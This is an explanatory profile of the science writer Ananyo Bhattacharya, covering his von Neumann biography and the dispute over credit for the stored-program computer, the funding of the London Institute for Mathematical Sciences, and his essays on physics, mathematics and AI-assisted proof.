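Suppose, to simplify, that the code 01 means "add" and the next two digits give a location in memory. Then 0125 is the instruction "add the number in location 25", but it is also the number 125. If the machine adds 1 to it, the instruction becomes "add the number in location 26". A short program can therefore work through a long list by changing its own instructions, and a new program can be loaded like any other data, without rewiring. This example assumes that memory is made up of numbered locations, but Priestley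 and Haigh (2019) found that this idea developed gradually and was not fully worked out in the EDVAC report.

The design was also simpler than the ENIAC's, with one unit for addition instead of 20. But the machine has to fetch instructions and data from memory one after another, which takes much longer than processing them. Engineers now call this the von Neumann bottleneck.

Bhattacharya then follows the design around the world. Goldstine had the report typed and sent out dozens of copies. Von Neumann also began building his own computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and he and Goldstine sent detailed progress reports to about 175 institutions (Bhattacharya said nearly 200 in the interview). In June 1948 a small machine in Manchester, based on the EDVAC design, took 52 minutes to run a 17-instruction program to find the largest factor of 262,144 other than the number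 itself. A few weeks earlier, Klára Dán had helped convert the ENIAC to work in a similar way, and she wrote an 800-instruction program for it that simulated neutrons in an atom bomb. IBM's first commercial computer, the 701, was practically a copy of the Princeton machine.

This part of the argument is strong because each step left documents or machines behind. The link from logic to engineering is weaker. Von Neumann knew Gödel's and Turing's fields and had written a letter of recommendation for Turing. But Bhattacharya's evidence that von Neumann saw the practical importance of Turing's paper comes from Goldstine, who said only that he was "sure" of it. The link matters to Bhattacharya, who since his Guardian columns had defended research done without a practical use in view. If work on the foundations of mathematics prepared von Neumann to design a computer, it is a very good example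 of the kind of benefit Bhattacharya had in mind.

### Turing, Eckert and Mauchly

Turing's claim rests on his having described the universal machine about nine years before the EDVAC report. Bhattacharya replies that nobody then saw it as the prototype of a practical computer, and that computer scientists only later adopted his paper as a foundation of their subject. When Turing planned a real machine, nine months after the EDVAC report, he cited the report. Even *What is a Computer?*, a page on a website about Turing, accepts that the report came first and is usually considered the origin of the modern computer.

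Eckert and Mauchly are a harder case because they worked on the same project. According to the same page, they had already realized that instructions could be stored inside the machine, in tubes of mercury that held data as pulses of sound. Only von Neumann's name appeared on the report, which, according to the page, denied them proper credit. They were furious and accused him of rehashing their work. A reader's letter in The New York Review of Books recalls a 2001 talk in which Mauchly's widow, Kay, described von Neumann going off after a meeting to write up their ideas as his own.

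Neither side has a neutral witness. Kay Mauchly was defending her husband, and the letter is a recollection of her talk. Goldstine was von Neumann's ally, and he may have been responsible for the bare title page, since he had the report typed and circulated. Von Neumann testified in 1947 that the report was meant to help clarify and coordinate "the thinking of the group". That suggests at least some of the ideas came from joint discussions, which would make the credit very hard to divide now.

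A historian studying the ENIAC pointed out on the mailing list of SIGCIS, a group for historians of computing, that people have disputed who deserves credit for the report's ideas, but not its impact. Bhattacharya's case is therefore sound if he means that von Neumann wrote the design that others followed. His further claim, that von Neumann saw the best structure for such a machine more clearly than anyone else on the ENIAC team, is less secure. Penguin went further in its blurb for *The Man from the Future*, claiming that von Neumann "created the first ever programmable digital computer". Bhattacharya's own account contradicts this, since the Princeton machine began work only in 1951.

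Eckert and Mauchly also quarrelled with von Neumann over patents. They hoped to patent parts of the design, while he wanted to keep as much of the field as possible "in the public domain". In 1973 an American judge ruled the ENIAC patent invalid. The court cited the EDVAC report as a disclosure made before the patent filing, according to KubeDojo's *Chapter 8*, so the report's circulation helped keep the computer free for others to build.

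Bhattacharya concludes that von Neumann's principles of sharing were part of computing from the start. In the interview, he called von Neumann the "godfather of the open source movement", whose members publish their programs for anyone to use and change. The movement's principles do resemble von Neumann's, but Bhattacharya does not trace a line of influence from him to its founders. He also describes the movement as a rejection of corporate secrecy, so sharing can hardly have been the general rule in the years between von Neumann's work and the movement's start.

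### What the reviewers thought

Most reviewers admired the book's explanations. David Bodanis wrote in the Financial Times that he had rarely seen anyone put von Neumann's work in context so comfortably. Gribbin, in the Literary Review, called it the best account he had seen of the work's significance across so many fields, though he thought the book narrowly fell short of another aim. The Economist also reviewed it favourably, but Bhattacharya had worked there until 2019.

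Reviewers disagreed about how hard the book is to understand. Kirkus Reviews said nonscientists could easily understand the explanations, whereas Publishers Weekly called the book "knotty" and probably too daunting for casual readers. Budiansky found the science clear almost everywhere except in quantum mechanics, which he doubted any popular account could explain. Readers who already know some physics will probably find it easier.

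Reviewers most often complained that the book has too little of von Neumann himself. Szalai wrote in her New York Times review, *The genius who saw tomorrow*, that he "recedes from view" as the book follows his ideas beyond his death. She had mixed feelings about this, since his daughter had said that thinking was his first love. Samanth Subramanian, in The New Republic, called Bhattacharya "less biographer than cartographer", but particularly liked how he showed the bomb and the computer developing side by side. Robinson wanted a comparison with Einstein, von Neumann's colleague at Princeton, who never felt at home in America and opposed the hydrogen bomb. Jon Turney, on The Arts Desk, was more forgiving and doubted that any ordinary person could convey what it was like to be von Neumann.

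In the Times Literary Supplement, Paul Duguid called the book an important survey but objected to how it assigned credit, writing that von Neumann "did not work alone" on the computer or the bomb. Bhattacharya's essay, published five months later, made the same case for von Neumann as before, although it set out Eckert and Mauchly's complaint.

Bhattacharya has responded to the complaint that the book says too little about von Neumann himself by saying that he never set out to write a conventional biography and that Penguin accepted this. That is a fair reply, although readers had reason to expect one from the subtitle, *The Visionary Life of John von Neumann*, and the publisher's description of the book as an "exhilarating new biography". It does not address Budiansky's charge of inaccuracy, because a history of ideas must also be accurate.

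The publisher's copy in the London Review Bookshop's listing describes *The Man from the Future* as a book of the year in the Financial Times and the Times Literary Supplement. Bhattacharya's profile on his newsletter, *Confections & Reputations*, as recorded by Reletter, says it was also an Amazon book of the year, and neither source mentions a prize.

Benjamín Labatut soon supplied some of the inner life that reviewers had found lacking, in *The MANIAC*, a novel with von Neumann as its central character. Bhattacharya told Frontline that it gave a compelling picture of a man with "almost demonic levels of energy". He had noticed that Labatut's previous book contained a vast amount of fiction about real scientists, but he later recommended *The MANIAC* in his newsletter as an excellent novel.

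## What has he done since the book, and what does he say about AI?

At the start of 2024 Bhattacharya became chief science writer at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, a charity that employs physicists and mathematicians to do theoretical research full-time. It has rooms in the Royal Institution, where he had debated with Chambers in 2012. According to the institute's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025), he writes about the institute and its discoveries for its website and the press. He also helps its scientists structure their papers and grant applications.

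Outside the job he writes a newsletter, *Confections & Reputations*, a mixture of science, history, politics and science fiction. Issues listed on Reletter include the last instalment of a serial, "The Coming of Enki", and an essay on why people hate maths. In January 2025 he used the newsletter and his Bluesky account, ananyo.bsky.social, to argue again that von Neumann deserves the credit for the modern computer. His von Neumann book had done well in Italy, and in December 2024 he discussed it with the physicist and novelist Paolo Giordano at the Rome book fair. According to his profile on the institute's website, he is working on another book.

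### Who pays for the institute

The London Institute received £905,000 of its £907,000 income in 2024 from donations, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history London Institute for Mathematical Sciences*. About half came from the foundation of the former Russian oil tycoon Mikhail Khodorkovsky, which supports the institute's programme for Russian and Ukrainian scientists.

Income of this kind is unpredictable. It fell from £3.07m in 2023, and the institute spent £1.35m more than it received. The trustees said this was because large gifts had arrived in early 2025 instead of late 2024. They reported raising nearly £6m in the first eight months of 2025.

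In March 2026 Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, promised the institute £20m. The Times' *Crypto billionaire pardoned by Trump gives £20m to science* (2026) called this one of the largest single donations to any research institution other than Oxford or Cambridge. Half was an outright gift, and the other half was to match what the institute could raise elsewhere. The aim is an endowment of £60m. Withdrawing 4% of that each year would give the institute £2.4m, slightly more than it spent in 2024.

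In Civil Society's *Crypto tycoon commits £20m to another charity after recent large donation* (2026), Bhattacharya said on the institute's behalf that the timing of the remaining payments depended on how fast it found the matching £10m, and that it hoped to raise the full £60m within 12 months.

### Why physics produces new mathematics

In 1960 the physicist Eugene Wigner asked why mathematics works so well in physics. In *Why physics is unreasonably good at creating new math*, a feature for the magazine Nautilus, Bhattacharya (2024) asked instead why physics is so good at producing new mathematics. Archimedes and Newton both found new mathematics by thinking about physical problems, but the two subjects drifted apart in the middle of the twentieth century. They came back together from the 1970s, largely through the geometer Michael Atiyah, and physicists have since helped mathematicians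 with problems that had resisted solution for decades.

One of his examples comes from enumerative geometry, which counts the solutions to geometrical problems. An ancient problem of this type is to find how many circles touch three given circles (eight). In 1991 the physicists Philip Candelas, Xenia de la Ossa and their colleagues worked on a much harder one, counting certain curves on Calabi-Yau manifolds. These six-dimensional shapes are important in string theory, which holds that the universe is made of tiny vibrating strings.

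Bhattacharya leaves out the mechanism, which physicists call mirror symmetry. Two Calabi-Yau manifolds with different shapes can give rise to exactly the same physics, and a quantity that is very hard to work out on one may be fairly easy to work out on the other. Candelas's group took a manifold defined by an equation of degree five, did the calculation on its mirror partner, and obtained a series that begins

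5 + 2,875q + 4,876,875q² + …

On the original manifold, the same quantity is

5 + Σ n(d) d³ qᵈ/(1 − qᵈ)

Here n(d) is the number of curves of degree d. Straight lines have degree 1, and conics, such as ellipses, have degree 2. The two series must agree term by term. Comparing the q terms gives 2,875 lines in the manifold. In the q² term, each line contributes 1 and each conic contributes 2³, or 8, so the number of conics is (4,876,875 − 2,875)/8 = 609,250. The physicists could continue this way to degrees far beyond what geometers could manage at the time.

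The result also connected symplectic geometry and complex geometry, which mathematicians had studied separately for decades. Bhattacharya explains that mathematicians call such a link deep because it lets them use the tools of one field on the problems of the other.

He offers several explanations for the success of physics without choosing between them. The mathematician Timothy Gowers told him that physicists worry less about rigorous proof and so can explore faster. Atiyah thought that human brains, having evolved in the physical world, are suited to the mathematics found there. Daniele Molinini, a philosopher at the University of Bologna, argues that some physical principles, such as the conservation of energy, may be as necessary as theorems. The physicist Max Tegmark believes that the universe is itself mathematical. Bhattacharya objects that known physics uses only a tiny part of all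 possible mathematics, so Tegmark's idea doesn't explain why that part should be unusually rich.

His most revealing example is Lord Kelvin's false theory of atoms. In the nineteenth century, Kelvin pictured atoms as knotted rings, with a different knot for each chemical element. This led to the mathematical theory of knots, which now helps scientists understand tangled DNA. Kelvin's theory was neither a necessary truth nor a correct description of the universe, so neither can explain why it helped mathematics. The example therefore favours a more modest explanation, which Bhattacharya also considers, that physics gives mathematicians a definite problem and some idea of where to look. He does not estimate how often physical ideas lead mathematicians nowhere, so readers can't judge from the feature how reliable a guide physics is.

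He returned to the subject in July 2025 with a *Nature* feature on the geometric Langlands proof. The proof runs to five papers and 800 pages. It is part of a programme to connect distant parts of mathematics, and it draws on ideas from conformal field theory, a branch of physics.

### Promoting research and reporting on it

The Nautilus feature is also part of his job. The trustees of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences cite it in their account of the institute's communications. The institute also includes the feature on a press coverage page, where it describes its opinion pieces as a way to "promote our mission".

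Much of the feature is ordinary reporting, and most of the people Bhattacharya interviewed work outside the institute. But he quotes Yang-Hui He, a fellow there, more than anyone else. Bhattacharya also describes an unexpected link between topology and the study of symmetry that Yang-Hui He found with Federico Carta, another scientist at the institute, and no outside expert comments on its importance. The feature gives both men's affiliation, and Nautilus's author page gives Bhattacharya's, so readers can work out the connection.

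A reporter can conclude that a discovery is minor or that the researchers oversold it, but a writer whose employer made the discovery has a reason to present it well, particularly if the employer depends on donors. The writing may still be accurate, but it lacks the independence Bhattacharya demanded of journalists in 2011. He now helps scientists apply for grants, though in 2011 he was wary of their interest in getting the next one. He does not discuss this change in the Nautilus feature or in his later articles on AI.

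### What is a proof for?

Bhattacharya's Spectator article *AI is revolutionising mathematics*, which The Spectator Australia carried on 4 May 2026, begins with two recent events. In the first, Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced mathematical training, used a ChatGPT Pro subscription to solve a 60-year-old problem from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician known for the many problems he posed.

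Bhattacharya saw this as a hint that mathematics might open up to anyone with persistence, imagination and the right tools. But Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* credits ChatGPT with the proof and with a method that no human had thought of. Price's success is good evidence that an amateur can now obtain a new proof, but weaker evidence that amateurs can do the mathematics themselves.

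The second event concerned Math, Inc., an AI start-up, and a famous proof by the mathematician Maryna Viazovska about the densest way to pack equal spheres in 24 dimensions. In March the company announced that its system, Gauss, had translated the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A member of the company told Scientific American that it gave Gauss only the paper, and that Gauss produced about 120,000 lines of code.

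Bhattacharya thought the obvious next step was for AI to write complete formal proofs that a computer could verify. "We are not there yet," he added, but he had no doubt that AI was heading that way.

His worry was that such proofs might be correct without helping anyone understand the result. He described AI's output as "forests of syntax" that mathematicians struggle to follow, whereas a good proof in a journal also explains why something is true. A simple case illustrates the difference. The sum of the first n odd numbers is always a square:

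1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2n − 1) = n²

One way to prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n² is to check that this holds for n = 1 and that adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, turns n² into (n + 1)². This establishes the result, but drawing each odd number as an L-shaped row of dots around the previous ones makes it clear why squares appear, because the dots form a larger square each time.

Neither of his two events shows the harm he feared. Experts could follow Price's proof well enough to judge that the method was new and might be useful elsewhere. Viazovska's proof already existed in readable form, so the translation only added a check. His objection applies better to a proof that exists only as thousands of lines of code.

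He also argued that once AI has proved a result, people have little incentive to look for a more illuminating proof, because the prestige goes to whoever is first. This is plausible for a student who needs a job, but there are important exceptions. Mathematicians first proved the prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers thin out, in 1896. More than 50 years later, Atle Selberg and Erdős himself found much more elementary proofs, and Selberg won a Fields Medal in 1950 partly for this work.

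In the last part of the article, Bhattacharya extended the argument to art and literature. He thought much of their value lies in the effort of making them, and that people who dismiss human work because a machine can produce something similar confuse the product with the process. He welcomed AI tools that check proofs, suggest ideas or remove drudgery, but wanted them to remain "servants of understanding, not substitutes for it".

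### A more hopeful article in Nature

Five weeks later Bhattacharya and four co-authors published a comment in *Nature*, *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* (Burtsev, He and colleagues, 2026), for which he was the corresponding author. They argued that AI was adding to human creativity and invited researchers to use it more.

They divided research into four overlapping stages: choosing questions, making ideas precise, proposing conjectures, and solving and checking. They thought AI was weakest at choosing questions because it lacked "taste", a sense of which questions matter and why. It produced many conjectures, but most were trivial, already known or false, and people had to pick out the good ones. One success came from Yang-Hui He's own research in 2022, when he and others used AI to study large sets of elliptic curves, which are important in number theory, and found wave-like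 patterns that they named murmurations, after the flocking of starlings.

The comment is more positive about formal proof than the Spectator article. Burtsev and colleagues pointed out that translating an argument into Lean can deepen understanding, because mathematicians must spell out every assumption. Terence Tao found a subtle gap in the logic of one of his own papers this way. The two articles are compatible, since people may learn a lot from working through a translation themselves but not from receiving 120,000 lines of finished code. Burtsev and colleagues also ask for future systems that can explain their insights, which would meet much of Bhattacharya's objection.

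The London Institute for Mathematical Sciences had a stake in the subject. It had launched a company, Irix, in October 2024 to speed up discovery with machines, and an AI company had pledged the institute £1.6m for junior fellows and visitors. Another author, Thore Graepel, works at Google DeepMind, whose systems the comment praises. The institute lists him as one of its governors, who help it raise money. *Nature* noted that the authors had competing interests and linked to the details.

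Burtsev and colleagues wrote that people still made the decisive creative leaps, and that no AI system had invented a radically new concept. Later results have made the first claim much harder to defend. Kakaes reported in *Transformation*, a column for Quanta Magazine, that OpenAI's mathematicians had directed 10,000 AI agents that resolved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Kakaes also reported in the column that a large language model had discovered an elusive "complex structure", a consistent way to use complex numbers as coordinates, on the six-dimensional sphere.

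### AI risk and regulation

Bhattacharya has said little about AI safety. The *Spectator* article and the *Nature* comment do not discuss accidents, misuse or loss of human control, and they propose no regulation. In *The Spectator*, he warns of cultural damage, specifically that people may stop valuing the work of understanding and creating things. His book covers von Neumann's belief that bans on dangerous technologies would fail, but neither article applies that belief to AI.

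He had a chance to raise such questions on 13 October 2025, when he and Thomas Fink, director of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, interviewed the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram before an invited audience. The institute's *Meet Stephen Wolfram* (2025) lists the organisation of science and the effect of AI on mathematics and physics among the topics, but not AI safety. A Financial Times columnist later quoted the interview in a piece on the AI boom. In his own post about the event, Bhattacharya mentions a round of quick questions, with 90 seconds for each answer, and quotes one, "So Stephen, Is there a God?"
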